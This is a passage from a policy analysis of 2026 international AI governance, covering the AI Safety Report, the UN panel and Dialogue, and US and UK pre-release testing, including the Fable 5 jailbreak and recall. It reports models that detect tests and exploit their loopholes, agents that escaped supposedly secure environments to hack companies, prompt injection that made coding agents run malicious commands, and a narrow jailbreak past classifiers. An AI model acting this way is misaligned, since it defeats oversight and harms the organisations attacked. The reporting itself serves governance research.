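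The group then began to publish shorter updates between the full editions. In the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that AI was moving too quickly for one publication a year. They cited a set of software and reasoning tasks that researchers grade by how long a person would need to complete them. Within a year, the length of task that the best AI systems could complete in half of their attempts had grown from 18 minutes to more than two hours.

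The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered as separate risks, to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI. Bengio wrote in the foreword that he had consulted widely on the change. He thought a rigorous review was most valuable where uncertainty was greatest, and wanted to avoid repeating the work of the new UN panel.

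The new scope is still fairly broad. The report keeps labour markets and adds a section on human autonomy. Alondra Nelson, one of its senior advisers, said in New Delhi that she stayed involved because the report goes beyond individual catastrophes to cover many harms that happen at once and add up. Another new section, on how society can withstand harm and recover from it, partly addresses the objection in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the 2025 edition dealt mostly with technical ways of reducing risk.

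But ministers may have different priorities. Singapore's Josephine Teo told the same meeting that almost every policymaker she met was upset about harmful AI-generated images, and that her colleagues in Southeast Asia would lose interest if the discussion seemed too theoretical. The 2026 edition covers such images, but only as a small part of a report mainly about frontier AI.

### What the group found in 2026, and what has changed since

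The most important finding for governments was probably that tests before a model's release had become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models now more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until people were already using the model. In their October 2025 update, they had written that a small number of studies had found this behavior in models, mainly in laboratories. Most of what governments and companies promised at the summits, including the thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, depends on such tests.

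Other findings from the same edition include:

- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.
- Criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in real cyberattacks, according to security analyses by AI companies.
- Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into law.
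- At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population did, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%.

Some of this is already badly out of date. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The situation with cyberattacks changed even faster. In New Delhi, Adam Beaumont of the UK AI Security Institute praised the report's account of how AI helps with individual stages of an attack, and added that the institute had not yet seen a fully autonomous one. By August, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. These incidents do not strictly contradict the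 group's judgement that AI systems could not yet escape human control permanently, but they gave any minister who found that judgement reassuring in February good reason to reconsider.

### Why is the United States missing?

Twenty-nine countries nominated experts for the 2026 edition, according to Bengio and colleagues. These are the same countries as in 2025, minus the United States. The change is easy to miss because the front matter refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which includes the EU, the OECD and the UN.

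The American government took part from the start. Saif Khan of the Commerce Department was its nominee for the interim report and the first full report. The membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* shows that Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer, was the nominee in July 2025, several months into President Trump's second term. The update that November still gave the number of countries as 30.

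When the report came out in February, Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier drafts but had declined to sign the final version. He added that the more consensus around the world, the better. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether American officials disliked something in the text or did not want the country's name on an international document about AI risk.

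The second explanation seems more likely. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. Axios (2025) reported that Vice President Vance had told the Paris AI summit that nobody would win at AI through "hand-wringing about safety". But the administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a few weeks after the report came out, so it did not reject every international text on AI. The report commits a government to no more than the declaration did, but it covers what could go wrong in much more detail.

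The refusal had little effect on the text. Researchers at American universities helped write it, and the largest American AI companies reviewed it. Under the IPCC's procedure, the same refusal could have blocked the summary or forced the writers to change it. The loss is mostly political, because the US government has the most authority over frontier developers. Without its name on the findings, other countries will find it harder to hold American officials to them.

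### Can an advocate be a neutral chair?

Bengio asks governments to adopt licensing, compulsory insurance and international agreements on AI. He also runs a non-profit that develops safer AI and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). A government that opposes regulation could reasonably suspect that a report he directs exaggerates the dangers. Seoighe's complaint about the interim report gives this suspicion some support, though he objected to the tone and did not dispute the evidence.

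In New Delhi, Bengio acknowledged that he was biased, as he thought everyone was. He said scientists should therefore put only what they are sure of into an official text, and should work in a group whose members catch each other when someone goes too far. The report's group includes people who disagree with him. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are Princeton computer scientists who have argued that AI is a "normal" technology whose effects will spread slowly.

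The results so far do not suggest that the group exaggerates what AI can do. The group had not expected o3, and the programming tasks that agents could handle at the start of 2026 soon looked modest. A rule against writing anything uncertain makes underestimates more likely when the technology is improving quickly.

However, colleagues can correct a false statement more easily than a slanted choice of subjects. In 2026 the group dropped risks such as bias and copyright, which are not central to Bengio's campaigning, and kept loss of control and biological weapons, which are. There are good reasons for that choice, including the Bletchley Declaration's emphasis on frontier AI, but it would be easier to defend if a second chair with different views had shared the decision.

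### The British secretariat

Nine of the fourteen people in the 2026 secretariat worked for the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five for Mila. The British state also owns the report's copyright. Officials who collect comments and coordinate edits can affect which objections get attention, even if they write none of the text. The AI Security Institute also tests new models with their developers' cooperation, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with companies whose safeguards the report assesses.

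The British government says that neither governments nor industry influenced the content of the 2025 edition. Bengio wrote in his foreword that it was important to him that the government guarantee the scientists' "complete independence". These assurances come from the people who run the project, but they are somewhat more credible because the project publishes the names of the secretariat's staff and of nearly everyone who wrote or reviewed the text.

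In January 2025 the UK government promised to provide the report's secretariat until countries agreed on a suitable long-term international home, and mentioned talks at the UN and in the network of AI safety institutes. A year later the secretariat was still in London. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School have suggested that safety institutes around the world should produce such reports together. That would reduce British influence, but governments would also do more of the work. A move to the UN could bring back the political pressure that the present arrangement avoids.

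### Evidence without recommendations

The 2024 rules require the reports to be "neutral on policy issues". This makes it easier for countries as different as China, Saudi Arabia and France to support the same document. But it also means that a minister can learn from the 2026 edition that safety tests are getting less reliable, but not whether to demand more tests, delay releases or spend the money elsewhere.

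Nelson defended this limit in New Delhi, in a discussion transcribed by Digital Watch. She argued that countries will want different policies, and that the report should set out the best of what is known at a time when much of the world's information about AI comes from journalism. Each section, she said, already ends by discussing what the findings mean for policymakers. She thought governments lacked the political will to make hard decisions, and hoped that solid evidence would give politicians "stronger political spines". Stephen Clare, one of the report's lead writers, made a more modest case, telling China Daily that policymakers of any persuasion should make it a priority to understand the situation better.

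Bengio also thought the ban on recommendations had been a good starting point. At the same meeting, he proposed drawing up policy options as a step between the report and political decisions. Economists and social scientists would help write them, and one option would be to do nothing. To address unreliable tests, a list of options might compare longer testing before release with closer monitoring afterwards, and estimate what each would cost and miss.

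This would help ministers, but it would be harder to keep neutral than a summary of evidence. Someone would have to decide which policies are reasonable enough to include, and companies and governments would lobby over the list. The predictions would also be less reliable than the rest of the report, because few rules for frontier AI have existed long enough to measure their effects.

Climate scientists have long done something similar. When the UN set up the IPCC in 1988, it asked for recommendations that included "potential response strategies", and one of the panel's working groups compares ways of cutting emissions. The AI report's writers could publish the policy options separately, so that a country could support the evidence without being associated with any of the policies. Beaumont suggested another way to begin, with joint funding programmes in which researchers and policymakers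 would work through the options together.

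## What do the United Nations panel and Global Dialogue add?

Twenty-nine countries nominated experts for Bengio's latest Safety Report, and fewer than half of the world's states endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created two bodies meant to serve all countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on what AI can do and how it affects people. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss that evidence with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The two bodies have brought many more countries into the discussion and widened the range of evidence, but they have no power over the companies that build frontier AI.

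### How the two bodies fit together

Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory group on AI in October 2023, and a year later it recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. Governments accepted both the same month in a UN agreement called the Global Digital Compact, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). After months of negotiation over the details, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, considered this a substantive step at a time when UN members rarely agree.

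Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel reviews existing research and publishes one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular subjects when it sees a need. Its reports should be relevant to policy but should not prescribe it. The panel presents the annual report at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs can answer governments' questions in the Assembly up to twice a year.

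The Dialogue lasts no more than two days and alternates between Geneva and New York, alongside existing UN conferences. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the topics and afterwards write a summary that no government has to agree to. Before the end of the 2027 round, they must consult governments and look for "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings would be the closest thing to a negotiated result in the plan. The Assembly can then decide whether to continue either body.

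Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, defended this division of work when journalists asked why the panel had recommended nothing. According to a United Nations transcript, he said facts and preferences are different kinds of thing, and mixing them distorts the facts. Scientists would supply the facts, and governments at the Dialogue would decide what to do. The arrangement is sensible, but it depends heavily on a two-day meeting.

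### Who sits on the panel

Guterres held an open call and picked 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. He had to balance regions, genders and academic fields, and could not choose UN staff or more than two people with the same nationality or employer. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their judgement, and members must keep doing so. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments.

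The panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Another member, Balaraman Ravindran, complained in New Delhi that nearly all accounts of AI's social effects came from the West.

The Assembly appointed the whole list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States had asked for the vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to limit itself to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint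 Inspection Unit Members*. Six months earlier, no country had called for a vote on the resolution that created the two bodies.

Ukraine, which abstained along with Tunisia, supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee. Its representative said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions and helped to run a leading state-owned bank. A promise to serve in a personal capacity cannot entirely remove such doubts about a member's independence, including doubts about members from industry. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, members come from companies and governments as well as universities. Bengio had kept companies out of the first version of his own report, whereas the UN rules allow their employees to be members and rely on disclosure.

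Britain's representative asked the new members to agree on how they would write reports, weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. When the first report came out in July, the members wrote that they had "full discretion" over the content and that it reflected a broad consensus, though no member had to endorse every point. So governments appoint the panel but do not approve its text, whereas they do approve the climate panel's summaries. But *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others, who thought the report did not establish the panel's independence.

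Funding is another weak point. The Assembly told Guterres to support both bodies from existing resources and invited donations, which the UN must make public. Donors to the first report included Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation. The Fudan analysts observed that rich countries and a few foundations still pay for most international work of this kind, even when it is meant for poorer countries. A panel that depends on donations may also struggle to plan much beyond its next report.

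### What the panel found

The members wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half and released it on 1 July 2026. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The preliminary one covers seven domains, which the United Nations (2026) lists as:

- AI science, advances and trajectories;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security, systems and the environment;
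- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

The main warning from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is that safeguards cannot keep up with what AI can do. To show how fast AI is progressing, the panel cites Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI. The best scores rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Companies design most of the methods for testing the safety of their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some developers have held back models that crossed their internal danger thresholds, but nobody outside the companies verifies those thresholds.

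AI agents make the problem worse. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that widely used coding agents would read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Human review at the end of the process does not automatically help. The panel prefers to use human reviewers where uncertainty is high, context matters or a decision involves ethics. It also noted that nobody has yet defined "human oversight" as a requirement that an inspector could measure.

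Much of this also appears in Bengio's other report. The UN panel adds more about how the effects of AI depend on where people use it. Among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. A labour minister elsewhere therefore cannot assume that the American figure applies to their country. In India, AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The screening saved the sight of thousands because a care network already existed to treat people who had the disease.

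Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards against misuse may also miss local habits. The panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that works through mobile money services in local languages. A British or American institute that tests a model in English could easily overlook these failures.

The panel found the evidence too thin for firm conclusions on several subjects, including productivity and jobs across whole economies, environmental costs, supply chains, and the risk of chemical and biological misuse. It also could not say how well existing governance tools work. Dozens are in use, but the people who run them rarely measure their effects. This gap probably causes governments the most difficulty, because they have to choose among those tools now.

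Military AI is missing for a different reason. The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military matters, so the panel did not examine autonomous weapons, as Mila pointed out when the report came out. That limit probably made it easier for rival military powers to accept the resolution. But it also means the panel can only partly inform governments about how AI might affect their security, since it covers cyberattacks by criminals but not military uses of AI.

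Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from very different backgrounds had to agree on them. That makes exaggeration less likely, but it also means that officials who treat the report as a best estimate of the danger will probably underestimate it. The members were less strict about avoiding recommendations. They wrote, for instance, that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, a policy view that many scientists share but the American government does not.

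The panel has since published shorter briefs, including one in September on that summer's AI agent incident.

### The first Global Dialogue

All 193 member states took part in the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, together with companies, academics and civil society groups. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to bring all of them together. The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. They had spent six months on consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. They organised the programme around four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divide between countries that have it and those that do not, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights (United Nations (2026)).

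In the submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. For many governments, the most immediate danger is being left out. Tammsaar told Kawamori, in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, that developing countries feared they might never catch up, and López pointed out that some still struggle with basic internet connections.

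China had similarly urged the panel in February to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where she spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The European Union wanted an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were also building their own groups. In late June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Each group gives its sponsor more influence than it would have among the UN's 193 member states.

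The Dialogue produced little that anyone could enforce. Guterres set out four priorities, which IISD, a sustainable development think tank, lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He also proposed a child safety pledge. One of the more concrete results was a coalition of states and UN agencies for children's rights, formed after a campaign led by a charity (5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit*).

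Several experts who discussed the summer's meetings with Tanner and colleagues thought that governments from the global south had their first real chance to shape AI governance, and that the panel had pushed the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building towards safety. Others found the talks abstract and could not see what would come next. Two months later, Bengio asked the Security Council for a "real global dialogue", so he apparently did not think Geneva had been enough.

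### Bridgetown

Guterres tried to speed things up with a special summit on AI safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports more than 250 participants from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), the organisers expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend, again excluded military uses of AI, and planned no negotiated text.

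At the end, Guterres asked UN members to develop a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" within a year, with credible, independent oversight. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. It would also provide help for countries that cannot manage these things alone (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). He also wanted countries to learn from each other's serious incidents and near misses, similar to the shared reporting system Bengio had requested in September.

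Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, tried to limit expectations before the summit. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said. Countries could use the framework to build their own arrangements for AI safety. A voluntary guide might be ready in a year, but real oversight of frontier developers would need the consent of governments that have so far refused it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade those governments.

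The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is mostly an appeal to governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global south, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power.

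More computing power can help with safety because many countries cannot test a model that someone else built, or respond when a criminal uses one against them. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, compared with six in low-income countries. In a brief released the day before the summit, the scientific panel recommended no particular spending but highlighted the value of testing AI in a country's own languages. A state without an AI company could do such tests, and the results would help everyone who relies on the same models.

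### Does it help to include every country?

Guterres argues that only the UN can lead on AI because only the UN represents the whole world. He said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before joined any discussion on AI. That figure is probably a little high, or leaves out some meetings, since it implies that only 82 countries had joined one before, and 86 had already endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. But it is close to a count the panel cites from the UN's trade and development body, which found 118 countries outside the major discussions, so Guterres is right that many countries had been left out. These countries will live with the effects of frontier AI but had almost no say in the earlier rules.

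The UN's legitimacy does not make it capable, however. Guterres admitted that the UN and other bodies from the 1940s are "not adequately equipped" for a world in which power is moving from states to a few companies.

Critics can also point out that the UN is slow. Almost two years passed between the agreement to hold a Dialogue and its first meeting, which lasted two days. The panel has been much quicker. It finished a report less than five months after its appointment, mainly because no government had to approve the wording. But the report's figures stopped in May, and Ressa said in July that they already felt old. The panel can partly make up for this with short briefs, but the Dialogue has no similar way to meet at short notice.

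Duplication is also a fair complaint. Participants in the discussion with Tanner and colleagues noticed that the panel's report and the Safety Report agree on many risks, but Bengio leads both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The UN report does cover more of ordinary life, such as schools, farming and human rights, and it draws on a wider range of countries. The number of political initiatives is harder to justify. Norway and Finland have a call for the control of frontier AI models, backed by 32 states and the European Commission. France has its own call on AI security, signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. A week after Bridgetown, Britain announced the Manchester Compact, which would also cover independent checks and incident reports. Small foreign ministries cannot follow all of these, and companies may prefer whichever would require the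 least of them.

The most serious objection is that neither UN body has authority over developers. The panel can study published research but cannot demand a company's test results, and the Dialogue cannot stop a release. Supporters reply that countries without AI companies can still set conditions as customers. President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the French call before selling in a market. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted sales to be conditional on every buyer having a "kill switch", a right to cut off a model in an emergency.

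These ideas would give small states some control over the AI they buy. They would not protect a bank in Barbados from an agent that someone runs in another country, so Mottley also wanted the developer to pay for the damage in such a case. Barbados is too small a market to impose such terms alone. A large group of countries could bargain for them together, and the UN's meetings give them a place to organise, even if the United States stays out.

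## How do government institutes test AI systems with companies and researchers?

The UN panel can study only what AI companies choose to publish. Some governments have instead hired researchers to test new models, usually before release and with the developer's permission. The best-known institutes doing this pre-deployment testing are in Britain and the United States. They have depended on voluntary agreements, and developers have decided what to do about the results. In June 2026, however, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. American developers now seem to need official approval to release their most capable models, although no law requires it.

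### Bringing researchers into government

Britain recruited researchers directly to build the expertise that Bengio and colleagues thought governments lacked. The researchers joined the Frontier AI Taskforce and then the AI Safety Institute, which replaced the taskforce later in 2023. Britain renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its staff studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, and their work covered the systems' abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, among other things. The institute also gives grants to outside researchers.

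Staff at the AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they wanted to contribute to standards the whole industry could use, and were not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Companies may show more to testers who cannot punish them, but they can also ignore what those testers find.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It also began as an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that regulations had long been used "under the guise of national security", MeriTalk reported. In September 2026, President Trump announced a voluntary safety accord with AI companies and officially renamed AI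 "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it was still CAISI during that summer's events.

Its mandate is narrower than Bengio's list of risks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page directs the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not among the examples. The institute also has to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which may make it awkward for the institute to publish unfavorable findings about American products.

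It has also had trouble keeping its leaders. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job (TechNews, *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數*, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

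Saif Khan, the American nominee to Bengio's Safety Report under the previous administration, blamed the government's dismissive attitude to AI risk. PYMNTS quoted him as saying there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work". That was probably too sweeping, since CAISI did employ people who could test models. But the White House plainly wanted closer control of the work than it had when the institute answered only to the Commerce Department.

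### What happens in a test

A test begins with an agreement on access. CAISI announced the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. These gave CAISI access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

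Under the 2026 agreements, developers may supply versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers want these versions because a model with its normal safeguards refuses dangerous requests, so they learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues had wanted auditors on site during a model's development, but the agreements would still not put them there.

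Testers also have little time. Under a June 2026 executive order by President Trump, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which some in the industry considered too onerous, according to CNAS's annotated copy of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Some testers said they were getting far less time than before, while models' abilities were becoming harder to measure and computing costs were rising sharply (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026)).

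Once the testers have the model, they decide what they want to find out. To learn whether it could help a skilled attacker, they need to see its best performance, so they keep adjusting its instructions, settings and software tools. Researchers call this "elicitation". If the testers want to know how the model will behave for ordinary users, they set it up as those users would.

They then read records of what the model did, because a low score can mean that the test software failed, and a high score can mean that the model found a loophole. In the report, they should describe each evaluation separately, say how uncertain the results are, and put the main findings in language policymakers can follow. Institutes from ten jurisdictions, including Britain and the United States, agreed on principles like these in San Diego in 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus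 and open questions in AI evaluations*.

The public may see little of this testing. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, noted that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. De Mooy (2026) noted in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its assessments. If it did, it allowed exceptions, because NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

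After the tests, the developer decides whether to release the model. Neither institute has the legal power to stop it. Unless another part of the government steps in, officials can only tell the company what they found and hope it makes changes.

### The testing of Claude Fable 5

The American government did intervene over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The company published accounts of the tests before and after the model's release, which show what the testers were looking for.

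Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic intended Fable 5 for the general public, so it added much stronger safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block anything that looks like help with a cyberattack.

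In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to bypass these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards are called jailbreaks. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic warned that someone probably would eventually.

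Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. Within three days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a narrower jailbreak. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's evidence with officials and gave the same tasks to weaker models to see how much Fable 5 added to what an attacker could already get elsewhere. Several of these models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit code. Although the jailbreak worked, by this measure it gave attackers no capability they couldn't already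 get from other models.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier with the government's help, and it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed, by the company's account, that they were "extraordinarily strong". The new classifier interrupts harmless programming work more often than the old one, and passes the blocked requests to an older model.

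All these figures come from a company that badly wanted its product back on sale, so an independent report would be stronger evidence. Even so, the case illustrates the limits of testing. Thousands of hours of testing had apparently missed a technique that the government learned of three days after the launch. The testers had looked hardest for universal jailbreaks, and there are too many narrow ones to try them all.

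The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. With such a scale, officials could at least have explained in June which part of the finding worried them.

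The case shows how far testing had moved from the first agreements:

| | Agreements of August 2024 | Practice by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with American agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI | Also Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| What testers receive | Major new models, before and after release | Also models with reduced safeguards, and in Anthropic's case the safeguards themselves |
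| American agencies involved | NIST's institute | Also the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the White House |
| Who decides on release | The company | The company in law, but with the government's approval in practice |

### From voluntary testing to "de facto licensing"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that a previous Mythos model was unusually good at finding ways into other people's computers, which alarmed the government.

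The order created a category of "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) identifies using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose which other organisations get it first. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

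Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found gaps in the order. James Sanders noted that it covers cyber risks but not biological ones. It also applies only to models a company plans to release, so a developer could avoid review by keeping its most powerful systems for its own use. Daniel Remler called it a "mystery" that CAISI, which has experience in testing, did not at least share the lead. He also thought that giving an intelligence agency the central role might worry allies considering American technology.

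Ten days after the voluntary system began, the government turned to compulsion. Officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to hold back its new models, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it had to switch the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls in this way.

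The government said it feared that hostile actors would jailbreak the models. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls altogether. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

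On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it waited until 8 July for permission to launch the model widely. No export control applied to GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and probably did not need a formal order to comply.

Adam Conner gives this account in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). He argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one created it. The think tank is left-leaning and strongly opposed to the administration, and some of Conner's examples are hypothetical, such as officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. But he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have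 done the same. He wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review.

Anthropic took a similar position while its models were offline. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that the official letter gave no details of the security concern. It also argued that no frontier developer could release anything if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall.

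Congress has passed no such law, and the order does not rely on an existing one. According to Just Security, the courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. The administration therefore depends on companies' reluctance to refuse. Caleb Withers of CNAS noted that developers would keep the government's other "carrots and sticks" in mind. The Pentagon had already penalized Anthropic by labelling it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

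The government reportedly completed the detailed framework for early access in early August but refused to publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train a model to do well on a test if they knew the questions, and an attacker could learn from a list of dangerous abilities. But Sanders noted that evaluators who hide their questions usually publish their methods and results. De Mooy, a policy consultant, suggested export controls on encryption as a precedent. For decades the government published the encryption strength that would trigger a review but kept its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by naming the kinds of ability that would trigger a review.

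De Mooy also proposed that a model's release should go ahead automatically if the review misses its deadline, unless officials cite a legal power to stop it and give their reasons. Developers could appeal, and the government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed and what it decided. These measures would not require officials to reveal any test questions.

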